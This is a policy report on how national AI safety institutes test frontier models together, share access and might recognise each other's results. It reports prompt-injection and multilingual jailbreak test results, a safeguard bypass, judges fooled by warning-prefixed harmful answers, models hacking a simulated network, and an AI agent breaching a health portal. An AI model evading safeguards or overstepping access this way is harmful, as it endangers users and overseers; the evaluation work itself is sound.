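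Suppose two institutes each make 100 attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The safeguards fail 40 times for the first institute and 55 times for the second. Some difference is normal even if both are measuring the same thing, and the standard error gives the typical size of such chance differences. Here it is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

The 15-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors. If both institutes had the same true failure rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 3% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

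A difference this large is more likely to appear by chance when many institutes compare results. Ten institutes form 45 pairs, and on average one or two of them would differ this much by chance. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If each institute chose ten attacks and tried each one ten times, the real standard error would probably be larger than 7 points.

Two institutes can also appear to agree when the true rates differ. If the rates differed by 10 points and each institute made 100 attempts, they would fail to detect the difference about 70% of the time, using the usual cut-off of two standard errors. They would need nearly 400 attempts each for an 80% chance of detecting it.

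### November 2024: three institutes and one model

American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, testing Llama 3.1 405B. They chose public tests that were probably too easy for the model because they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn anything new about Llama.

One test consisted of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that they shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After the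 corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American institute and 94.8% for the British one. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples and the British team apparently had not, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

The second test measured reading comprehension and included questions that the passage didn't answer. The American institute scored the model at 82.7%, Singapore's at 77.5% and the UK's at 73.3%. This time nobody found a fault. The American institute had spent extra time on its prompt and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two had given it basic instructions. Debugging can't remove a difference like this, because the institutes tested the model under different conditions. They found it useful to report the range of scores across prompts, and they discussed registering methods before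 future tests.

Only the American institute ran the third test, which covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so part of that gap may have come from the test.

### Early 2025: the same questions in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which does not list the United States as a participant.

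The full results are in Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override their instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin.

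On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally within 10–15% of the English ones. Within these averages, the gaps were much larger for attacks on the model's instructions. In Japan's tests, such attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Korea's testers looked at 127 cases in which the model's Korean and English answers differed in substance. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29.

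#### What a translation changes

A translated question doesn't always test the same thing. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help break copyright, was about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's Cantonese grader pointed out that the poem is out of copyright in Canada, so helping was harmless there. One of the models also answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

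The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that the same output may be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. Members of an arrangement should therefore tell graders which country's circumstances to assume. Otherwise two institutes may grade the same answer differently, each correctly for the circumstances it assumed.

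#### Who grades the answers

The language model used as an automated judge disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge detected the warning and accepted these answers.

In the Japanese results, human graders found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable. The automated judge found only 41 of these, and it accepted every answer that the humans had accepted. If one country had graded the answers by hand and another by machine, they would have reported failure rates of about 20% and 10% for the same answers.

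Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. Korea's four reviewers disagreed substantially on several answers and sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading. Japan's testers noted that graders could see which model had produced an answer and what the automated judge had decided, which may have inflated the apparent agreement between the graders and the judge.

Singapore checked consistency with three runs in English and two in Japanese, but the published results come from a single run in each language. Vij and colleagues recommend several runs for every language in future.

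### July 2025: testing agents

The third exercise was the largest the Network's members had run. It tested agents, which the Network's July 2026 guidance does not cover. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States is again not among them, although one of the cybersecurity tests used code from the American institute.

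*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) explains that the participants mainly aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models. They withheld the models' names, and their results do not establish how dangerous any model is.

#### Data leaks and fraud

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two models as agents, a larger, closed model (Model A) and a smaller, open-weight one (Model B). Each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that no real person could lose money or data.

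Some tasks were outright requests to commit a crime, and the agent passed only by refusing. Others were ordinary requests that required reading a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent had to ignore or refuse. The rest were ordinary requests that an agent could handle carelessly, such as posting a set of messages when one contained a password. For these, the agent had to do the job safely or ask for clarification.

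Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes from the participating countries graded the results in their languages. The table shows overall pass rates.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | about 52% | about 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Swahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin | about 39% | about 27% |
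| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% |

The Japanese and Mandarin figures are estimates from the results for each type of task, weighted by the number of tasks.

Model A did best in English, but Model B did best in French, so English safeguards were not always the strongest. With 156 tasks per language, the standard error of a gap between two languages is roughly 5 or 6 points for Model A. Chance could explain most of the differences in the middle of the table, but it is very unlikely to explain the 24-point gap between English and Telugu, which is more than four standard errors. All the results come from single runs, so they don't show how repeatable the test was.

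An overall pass rate is hard to interpret because it counts both refusing criminal requests and completing ordinary work. France's testers recommend reporting each type of task separately. A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's testers suspect the models were just worse at following instructions in Farsi. The testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

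Weak language skills don't always make a model look safer. Both models refused when asked in English to pose as a Kenyan phone company and send a customer a fraudulent link, but complied when asked in Telugu.

Technical failures may have been another source of disagreement. Japan and Australia report identical pass rates for Model B on malicious tasks in English, 44% for fraud and 10% for leaks. But on the 25 ordinary tasks in English, Japan reports 28% (seven passes) and Australia 12% (three). Seah and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the Australian testers attribute the low rate mainly to failures to use the tools, and the two teams may have counted those failures differently. A shared procedure should specify whether a technical failure counts as a fail or is excluded from the calculation.

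#### Automated judges of agents

In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two other models acted as judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks (about 23% on average) and the other on 23–41% (about 28% on average). Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. These rates are higher than those in the second exercise, but the models and tasks also differed.

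The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders. Some overlooked that an agent had started a malicious task before stopping to ask a question. In Mandarin, though, both judges were stricter than the humans.

Japan's comparison of one automated judge with human graders shows that the judge's errors could be large in both directions. On the ordinary English tasks, the judge gave Model B a pass rate of 72%, compared with 28% from the human graders. On English leak tasks with a hidden instruction, it gave Model A 28%, compared with 84% from the humans. Because the errors go in both directions, some would cancel out in an overall average, and an institute can't correct the judge by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. The institute has to check the judge against people for each type of task and each language.

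#### Cybersecurity

The UK led the second strand. The UK's institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The testers used two public sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode with 79 tasks and the harder Cybench with 40, and normally gave each model ten attempts per task. They then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
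|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two versions with more guidance on how to reason | No significant effect overall |
| Tools | One of the main tools removed | No significant effect overall; the agents mostly found ways round it |
| Text allowance | Doubled from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of text) | Almost none |
| Temperature (randomness of answers) | Varied from 0.55 to 1.15 | Clear fall for one model, little change for the other |
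| Attempts per task | Up to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |

The choice of test mattered far more than any of these settings. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68% of Intercode attempts and about 11% of Cybench attempts. A success rate on hacking tasks is therefore of little use without the name of the test.

The finding about prompts seems to contradict the first exercise, in which the institute that worked hardest on its prompt scored up to nine points higher, but the exercises used different models and tests. A non-significant effect can also still be real. Model F's success on Intercode fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with one of the new prompts. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error were wide and they tried only two alternative prompts. They recommend testing settings on a few representative tasks before each full evaluation.

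Single attempts were unreliable. In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model E had both successes and failures on 39 tasks, and Model F on 45. If two institutes had each tried every task once, they could have disagreed on many of them by chance alone.

Software faults may also have lowered the scores. In one task, the prompt gave the file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the test machine couldn't download a required file, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. If all of Model F's affected attempts had succeeded without the faults, its success rate would have risen from about 57% to about 74%. The true effect was probably much smaller, since a keyword search also picks up harmless errors. But any fault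 that makes a model look less capable should concern a government testing whether that model is dangerous.

Testers can also make mistakes when they write up their results. In the detailed analysis, higher temperature lowered Model E's success and hardly affected Model F's. The summary of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeats the error. An official who read only the summary would adjust the temperature for the wrong model.

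A larger limitation of this strand is that the published analysis compares models and settings, not the three institutes' scores, although the institutes ran baseline tests to make sure their set-ups were consistent. In the other strand, Singapore ran nearly all the main tests itself. The exercise therefore identified many things that could make institutes' results differ, but it did not measure how much they differ.

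### The American and British tests before release

In late 2024, the American and British institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published a joint report on each. This showed that two governments could test unreleased models together on a developer's schedule, which the Network's exercises have not tried to do. The joint tests did not establish whether either institute would have reached the same findings alone.

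Since then, the two countries' testing has become harder to compare. Foreign testers can't rerun the classified American benchmark unless the US government shares it, and British access to American models was in dispute in autumn 2026. The United States also isn't listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, so the best public comparison of American and foreign scores is still the one from November 2024, which used easy tests and a model that is now old. An arrangement that relies on American results needs a more recent comparison.

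### Looking for the cause of a difference

When two institutes disagree, they should start with the checks that don't require running the model again. In the example with 40 and 55 failures, each institute can grade the other's 100 transcripts without seeing the original grades. If the second institute finds 52 failures in the first one's transcripts, grading accounts for 12 points of the 15-point difference, and the two should discuss their definition of a failure before doing anything else.

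If testers in different countries grade the same transcripts alike, their results differ because of how they ran the test. They can then compare their records of the model version, prompts, temperature, length limits and safeguards. They should also check the transcripts for answers that stop in the middle, files that wouldn't open and tools that didn't respond. This is essentially how the three institutes resolved their disagreement over the mathematics test in 2024.

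Each institute then repeats its own test. If the first institute gets 40, then 51, then 56, its test isn't very repeatable and the original gap may have had little to do with the other institute. If it keeps getting about 40, it can run the other institute's code and then change one thing at a time. If its result rises to 54 with the other institute's prompts and stays near 40 after every other change, the prompts are the likely cause, and the institutes can decide which ones suit the purpose of the test.

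Institutes should examine some transcripts even from tests on which their scores agree. In 2024, a low score from Singapore gave all three institutes a reason to examine the software. If they had all made the same mistake, their scores would have agreed and they might never have found it.

### What to ask for before relying on a foreign result

An official who receives a foreign test result will rarely be able to repeat the whole test, but can ask the institute that ran it for:

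- its score on an open model that other members have tested by the same method;
- the results of several complete runs, not just their average;
- a sample of answers graded by people who hadn't seen the automated judge's verdict, with missed harms and false alarms counted separately for each type of task and language;
- the number of attempts affected by technical faults, and the score with and without them;
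- results in the languages that the official's own country uses, checked by native speakers, or a plain statement that nobody tested them.

Comparing scores on an open model is probably the most useful of these checks for a country with few testers. Any institute can download the model and run it without anyone sharing a developer's secrets. If an institute's score differs greatly from the others' and nobody can explain why, its other results may be wrong too.

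An official needs more of this evidence when the result is close to the country's threshold. Suppose a country requires extra safeguards once a model completes 50 of 100 dangerous tasks. If a foreign institute reports 85, a ten-point difference due to testing method wouldn't change the decision. If it reports 45, the same difference could, so the official should have someone else repeat at least part of the test before relying on the result.

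## Giving foreign testers access to models

Testers can compare scores on an open model without anyone's permission. But the most capable models are usually closed, and a foreign institute can test one before release only if the developer agrees and the developer's government doesn't object. In 2026, Britain's AISI found that it couldn't rely on either condition being met.

### What testers need

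Testers need time with a model before its release. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time for a successful run as 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. At the median time, ten GPT-6 Astra runs in sequence would take nearly 18 days. An institute could finish them in a few days by running them in parallel, but it would still have to adapt its tests to the model, read the transcripts, and repeat some of the work if the developer changed the model.

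Foreign testers also need to use the model heavily. Successful runs of GPT-6 Astra were cheap, at a median of $429, but not every test will be. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's view that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An access agreement should therefore set how much compute the testers may use and who pays for it.

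Testers need both the ordinary version of the model and one with reduced safeguards to report separate results with safeguards on and off. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. Developers also often give the American institute, CAISI, versions with reduced safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

Technical support matters because an outsider often can't tell whether a model has failed a task or the connection to it is faulty. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* shows how far support can go. It covers agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the testers can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of a model from different points in training, and can talk to the staff responsible.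 A government institute needs less access than this to measure a model's hacking ability, but would need much of it to judge whether a developer's own monitoring works.

Finally, testers need permission to publish. Anthropic at first limited what organisations using Mythos, its model for cybersecurity work, could tell others about the vulnerabilities they found. It later let them inform other companies, governments, open-source maintainers and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Those organisations were mostly looking for flaws in software rather than evaluating Mythos, but a similar clause in a testing agreement could stop an institute from publishing important findings. A developer can fairly ask to read a draft, correct mistakes and have trade secrets removed. The agreement could give it two weeks to do so and leave the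 final decision on publication to the institute.

### The voluntary agreements

Foreign testers' access to models has depended on agreements that companies and governments can leave. According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. They tested two unreleased models together later that year.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow government testers to examine models before and after release, and to do some of the work in classified facilities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the White House's AI plan, so a change in policy can evidently change the terms.

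Microsoft made an agreement with AISI at the same time. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, the agreement covers research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards against them, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft also said it planned to share testing methods through the Network.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether such agreements are working. In January 2026, an MP asked which companies had given AISI their latest models before release. The minister answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

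But access had given British ministers valuable evidence of their own, so they didn't have to rely on the word of Anthropic or the US government. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. About a week after Anthropic announced the model, ministers cited AISI's testing in a warning to British businesses, Jarvis's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026).

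### The dispute over American models

The United States first restricted foreign users on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the decision to an Amazon researcher who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which might help hackers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

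A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order did cut off cyber defenders in allied countries. In a letter covered by Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), security chiefs and researchers, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness. On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted partners, including their foreign staff, from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and it lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later.

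The legal reasoning behind the order may outlast it. Mondaq calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. Reddie notes that the weights of a model like Mythos stay in the United States while customers abroad use it through the cloud. Foreign testers usually use models this way too, so if access counts as an export, an official in London might need an American licence to prompt a model.

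Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get Mythos 5.1. Unnamed British officials told the newspaper they feared a wider protectionist shift. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that week, after months of talks.

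AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, in a September letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes this passage. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. So at the start of September, OpenAI was still giving AISI its best model, but Anthropic was not.

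On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard. The White House and Anthropic didn't respond to Bloomberg at the time, and OpenAI declined to comment.

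According to Mint, Politico's sources attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior official called it "our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, which is hard to reconcile with such a policy unless the American review had finished by then. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. This is possible given the timing, but Anthropic hadn't confirmed it.

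The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic again gave no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This is the firmest evidence that access had continued or resumed, but Argon is a Google model, and the reported request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan didn't name the other models, and The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. He spoke of working with the US government to "retain" access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

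Events since then suggest that OpenAI, at least, is cooperating. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The exercise covered only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

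In late October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for more and better tests, but an American company or the White House can still refuse to share a model. Narayan acknowledged this when journalists asked whether the access would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he said, one must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

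### Should the home country go first?

The US government said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing models with partners. That is reasonable, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software will find some that American hospitals and government agencies haven't repaired. Until they repair them, each additional institution with access could leak details of a flaw or a password to an unrestricted model.

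Another reason for caution is that governments employ hackers as well as defenders, so an ally might keep a flaw for its own spies instead of reporting it. The British cyber centre that helped review Zero Energy's design is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. No one has accused Britain of misusing a model in this way, but an American official could fairly ask it to promise not to.

Allies answer that they bear the risk too. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and Australian officials disclosed the breach only in September. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. Allies' systems run much the same software as America's, but an ally that learns late about such a model has less time to prepare.

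Washington's argument is stronger for some repairs than for others. A few weeks' head start helps an American agency fix a badly configured network and does Britain little harm. But once PHP's maintainers publish a fix for a flaw in the language, attackers everywhere can study the fix to work out the flaw, so foreign governments need to be ready at the same time as American ones.

A review by the United States alone would also leave out some of the available expertise. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. AISI might find a weakness in an American model that CAISI would miss.

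Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects Washington to be unmoved by such arguments because it increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. This view overstates what AISI's tests can do, since the voluntary agreements give it no power to stop a release. Still, developers know that a published finding can embarrass a company or lead to new rules.

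The dispute could also involve national usage rules. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested in a social media post that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less. That was his own suggestion, not American policy. If a government adopted it, however, a disagreement over what models may say would end cooperation on testing whether they can break into a bank, and countries' permission to set different usage rules would mean little.

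There is a fairly good case for a short American head start, but only a weak case for leaving it open-ended. No government will ever finish securing all its systems, so a review without a deadline would effectively be a veto.

### Four ways to organise access

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Home country first, with a time limit | The home country's systems, through a head start on repairs | Some of the foreign testers' time, and exposure abroad in the meantime |
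| Simultaneous testing | Independent findings, and time to act on them | The head start; more people have early access |
| Host institute runs the foreign tests | Control over who uses the model | Secrecy of the foreign tests, and freedom to follow up surprises |
| Results shared without access | The model and the developer's secrets | Any direct check by the foreign government |

#### Home country first, with a time limit

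The limit has to protect the foreign testers' time, which a cap on the home country's review doesn't do by itself. Suppose a developer hands over a model 30 days before release, the home institute takes 14 days, and the foreign institute then needs 10. That leaves 6 days for repairs. If the developer hands it over only 15 days before release, the same 14-day review leaves the foreign testers one day, even though the home institute kept to the cap.

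A better rule would guarantee foreign testers a minimum period of access, say 10 days, before any release. If the home review overran, the launch would have to wait. Developers would dislike this, but it would give them a reason to hand models over early and to press their own government to finish on time. The home government could still extend its review in an emergency, provided it gave its partners a reason and a new date.

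The American order of June 2026 doesn't give allies this guarantee. An allied institute could presumably be one of the "trusted partners" that receive a model after the US government does, but it isn't entitled to be one.

An older model is a poor substitute while foreign testers wait for the new one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A government that had tested only the older model might have concluded that networks like Zero Energy were safe. Foreign testers can still use an older model to prepare their tests, so that they can start work on the new one as soon as they receive it.

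#### Simultaneous testing

If both institutes in the example start on day 1, the foreign one finishes on day 10, and the developer has 20 days instead of 6 to deal with what it finds. Each institute also forms its conclusions before seeing the other's.

The two institutes would have to test the same version of the model. If CAISI reports a weakness on day 5 and the developer repairs it the next day, AISI may find nothing on day 7 and conclude that CAISI was wrong. The developer should either leave the model unchanged until both have finished or tell both about every change.

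Giving foreign testers access to an unreleased model ends the home country's head start and increases the number of people who can use the model. Remote access reduces the second problem, since named testers can work on the developer's servers without holding a copy of the weights. A thief who stole a tester's password could use the model without its safeguards, but only until the developer closed the account. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, has warned that AI companies' own security wouldn't stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping out a few allied testers does little to reduce this larger risk of theft.

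#### Foreign tests run by the host institute

AISI could send its tests to CAISI, which would run them and return the results. This works best for automated tests with fixed tasks. It works poorly for red-teaming, because a person attacking a model decides what to try next based on the model's last answer.

The people who built a test are also the most likely to notice when something odd happens. On Zero Energy, a badly configured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI reported this as a limitation. An institute running somebody else's test might well have counted the successes without noticing the router problem.

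The foreign institute would have to show its tests to the host. It may not want to if it keeps them secret so that its testing doesn't share everyone else's blind spots. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. These methods might let one institute run another's questions without reading them, but members shouldn't rely on this yet.

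Countries could also send their testers abroad. A British tester, for example, could work at CAISI for a month, which the 2024 staff exchange agreement allows in principle. A rule like the June restriction would still apply to that tester inside the United States, so the exchange would need a standing exemption. The June letters suggest this is feasible, since Washington exempted the foreign employees of trusted partners within two weeks.

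#### Results without access

Sharing test results is the least risky way for a host to help its partners. It is also the only realistic way to help most countries, because they have no testers of their own. AISI and Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and work together on best practice, according to AISI.

A country that has its own testers would be considerably worse off relying on the host country's results. The host would decide what to test, what to pass on and when. It might also classify the results, and British ministers could then know that a model was dangerous without being able to warn businesses as they did in April.

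#### Combining them

An arrangement could use all four. The home institute would first have the model to itself for a week or two and run automated tests from its partners. Partners with capable testers would then get remote access for a guaranteed minimum period before release, and the other members would receive the results.

The United States would give up its open-ended veto under this plan in exchange for a good deal of testing that CAISI's small budget can't pay for. It is doubtful that Washington would accept, since it can keep the veto and still allow some of that testing whenever it chooses.

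Allies can't easily compel access for their testers. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. But if Britain barred untested models from its market and the US government forbade a developer to share its model with British testers, the developer would have to stay out of Britain, and British companies would lose a tool that their American competitors had. A threat to bar untested models is more credible from a market as large as the EU's. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains that the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act instead aims to keep the EU's access to important AI from depending on foreign governments.

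A written agreement between governments would at least make a refusal visible. It could require a government that blocks access to name the model, give its partners a reason and set a date for reconsidering the decision. In September 2026, the British public had to piece these facts together from leaks.

### Sharing what the testers find

A tester with good access will sometimes find things that would be reckless to publish. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, combined with what it calls selective disclosure. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as datasets on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, and insights into getting past safeguards.

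An institute may withhold test material because criminals could misuse it or because publication could contaminate the test. The reason affects how long the material should stay secret. An institute can describe a software flaw once most users have installed the fix, and it can publish test questions when it stops using them. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous may never be safe to publish.

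#### What the public can see

Zero Energy shows how much an institute can disclose without publishing working attack code. AISI reported the success rates, the time and cost of the runs, and the state of the safeguards. It also explained that the network was easier to attack than it might have been because no security team was watching, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. These details help readers judge how far the result applies to a real company.

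Advice can also be public. The British cyber centre called the result a significant step up and told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It urged them to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and to rehearse their response to an attack. A hospital can do both without knowing which techniques the models used.

However, news coverage tends to leave out caveats. TRT Haber reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the test in 5 hours and 18 minutes for $50, but those figures apparently came from its fastest run. The median was 15.4 hours and $168. Institutes can at least put the typical result and the main caveat in the first sentence of their summary.

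#### What trusted institutes and software maintainers should see

Unlike the public, an institute that wants to confirm a finding needs the prompts that got past the safeguards, the full transcripts and some of the hidden test questions. Institutes should share these only with others that can store them securely and have agreed not to pass them on. The sender should also be able to limit how the recipient uses them, for instance to repeating the test and protecting its own systems. Such limits would partly address the American worry about allied spies, although nobody could fully check compliance.

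Details of a software flaw should go first to whoever can repair it. If AISI finds a flaw in a program maintained by volunteers in Brazil, those volunteers need to know before the other institutes do, whether or not Brazil belongs to the arrangement. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about its limits on sharing findings from Mythos, when other lawmakers also feared that secrecy would hold back defenders. Anthropic's policy change removed much of that problem for its partners. Governments should avoid recreating it in their own testing agreements.

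#### Who decides what to withhold

Selective disclosure can protect reputations as easily as the public. A developer may call an embarrassing result dangerous to keep it from being published, and a government may do the same for a company it wants to promote. The institute that did the test should therefore decide what to withhold, after hearing the developer's objections. It could also publish a note describing what it left out, such as "two severe findings on biology, withheld because of misuse; next review in June". The note would give an attacker almost no useful information, but it would stop readers from assuming that a short report means the test found few problems.

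Members could also publish a record of access after each model's release, listing the institutes that tested it, the dates, and whether they had a version with reduced safeguards. Britain's refusal to give a running commentary makes some sense before a launch, when even the existence of a model may be a commercial secret. After the launch there is little left to protect, and other governments could check the record to see whether they had received the access they were promised.

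## Accepting another country's test results

Under mutual recognition, a ministry promises in advance to use a foreign institute's test results on a new model instead of ordering its own test. Governments have made such promises for decades about chemicals, security software, medical devices and aircraft, and their experience is a good guide to what an AI arrangement would need.

### How recognition works for chemicals

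The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a mutual recognition system for chemical safety tests since 1981 under its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981).

The members begin by agreeing on test methods. Their Test Guidelines now describe more than 160 methods and have been amended almost every year. In 2018 the OECD's governing council authorised a technical committee to make the amendments because they were purely technical. An AI arrangement would need to delegate amendments in a similar way, because its methods will go out of date much faster.

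Each country then approves its own testers. A laboratory has to follow the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which govern how it plans, runs, records and archives a study. One named director is responsible for the whole study, and staff not involved in it check that the laboratory follows the principles. The laboratory writes a plan beforehand and records deliberate changes to it separately from accidental departures. Red teams could adopt nearly all of these practices. A national monitoring programme inspects the laboratories periodically, and those that pass count as compliant, according to the OECD.

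The next step is for countries to evaluate each other's inspection programmes. The OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes on-site evaluations of every national programme. A country from outside the OECD starts as a provisional member, attends training and observes evaluations elsewhere. According to the OECD, it becomes a full member only after evaluators have visited and approved its programme. Seven non-OECD countries, including Argentina, Brazil and India, had become full members by the time of the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021).

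Once a country's programme has passed, the other countries must accept its data. This part of the decision is legally binding, and the OECD's slogan for it is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere".

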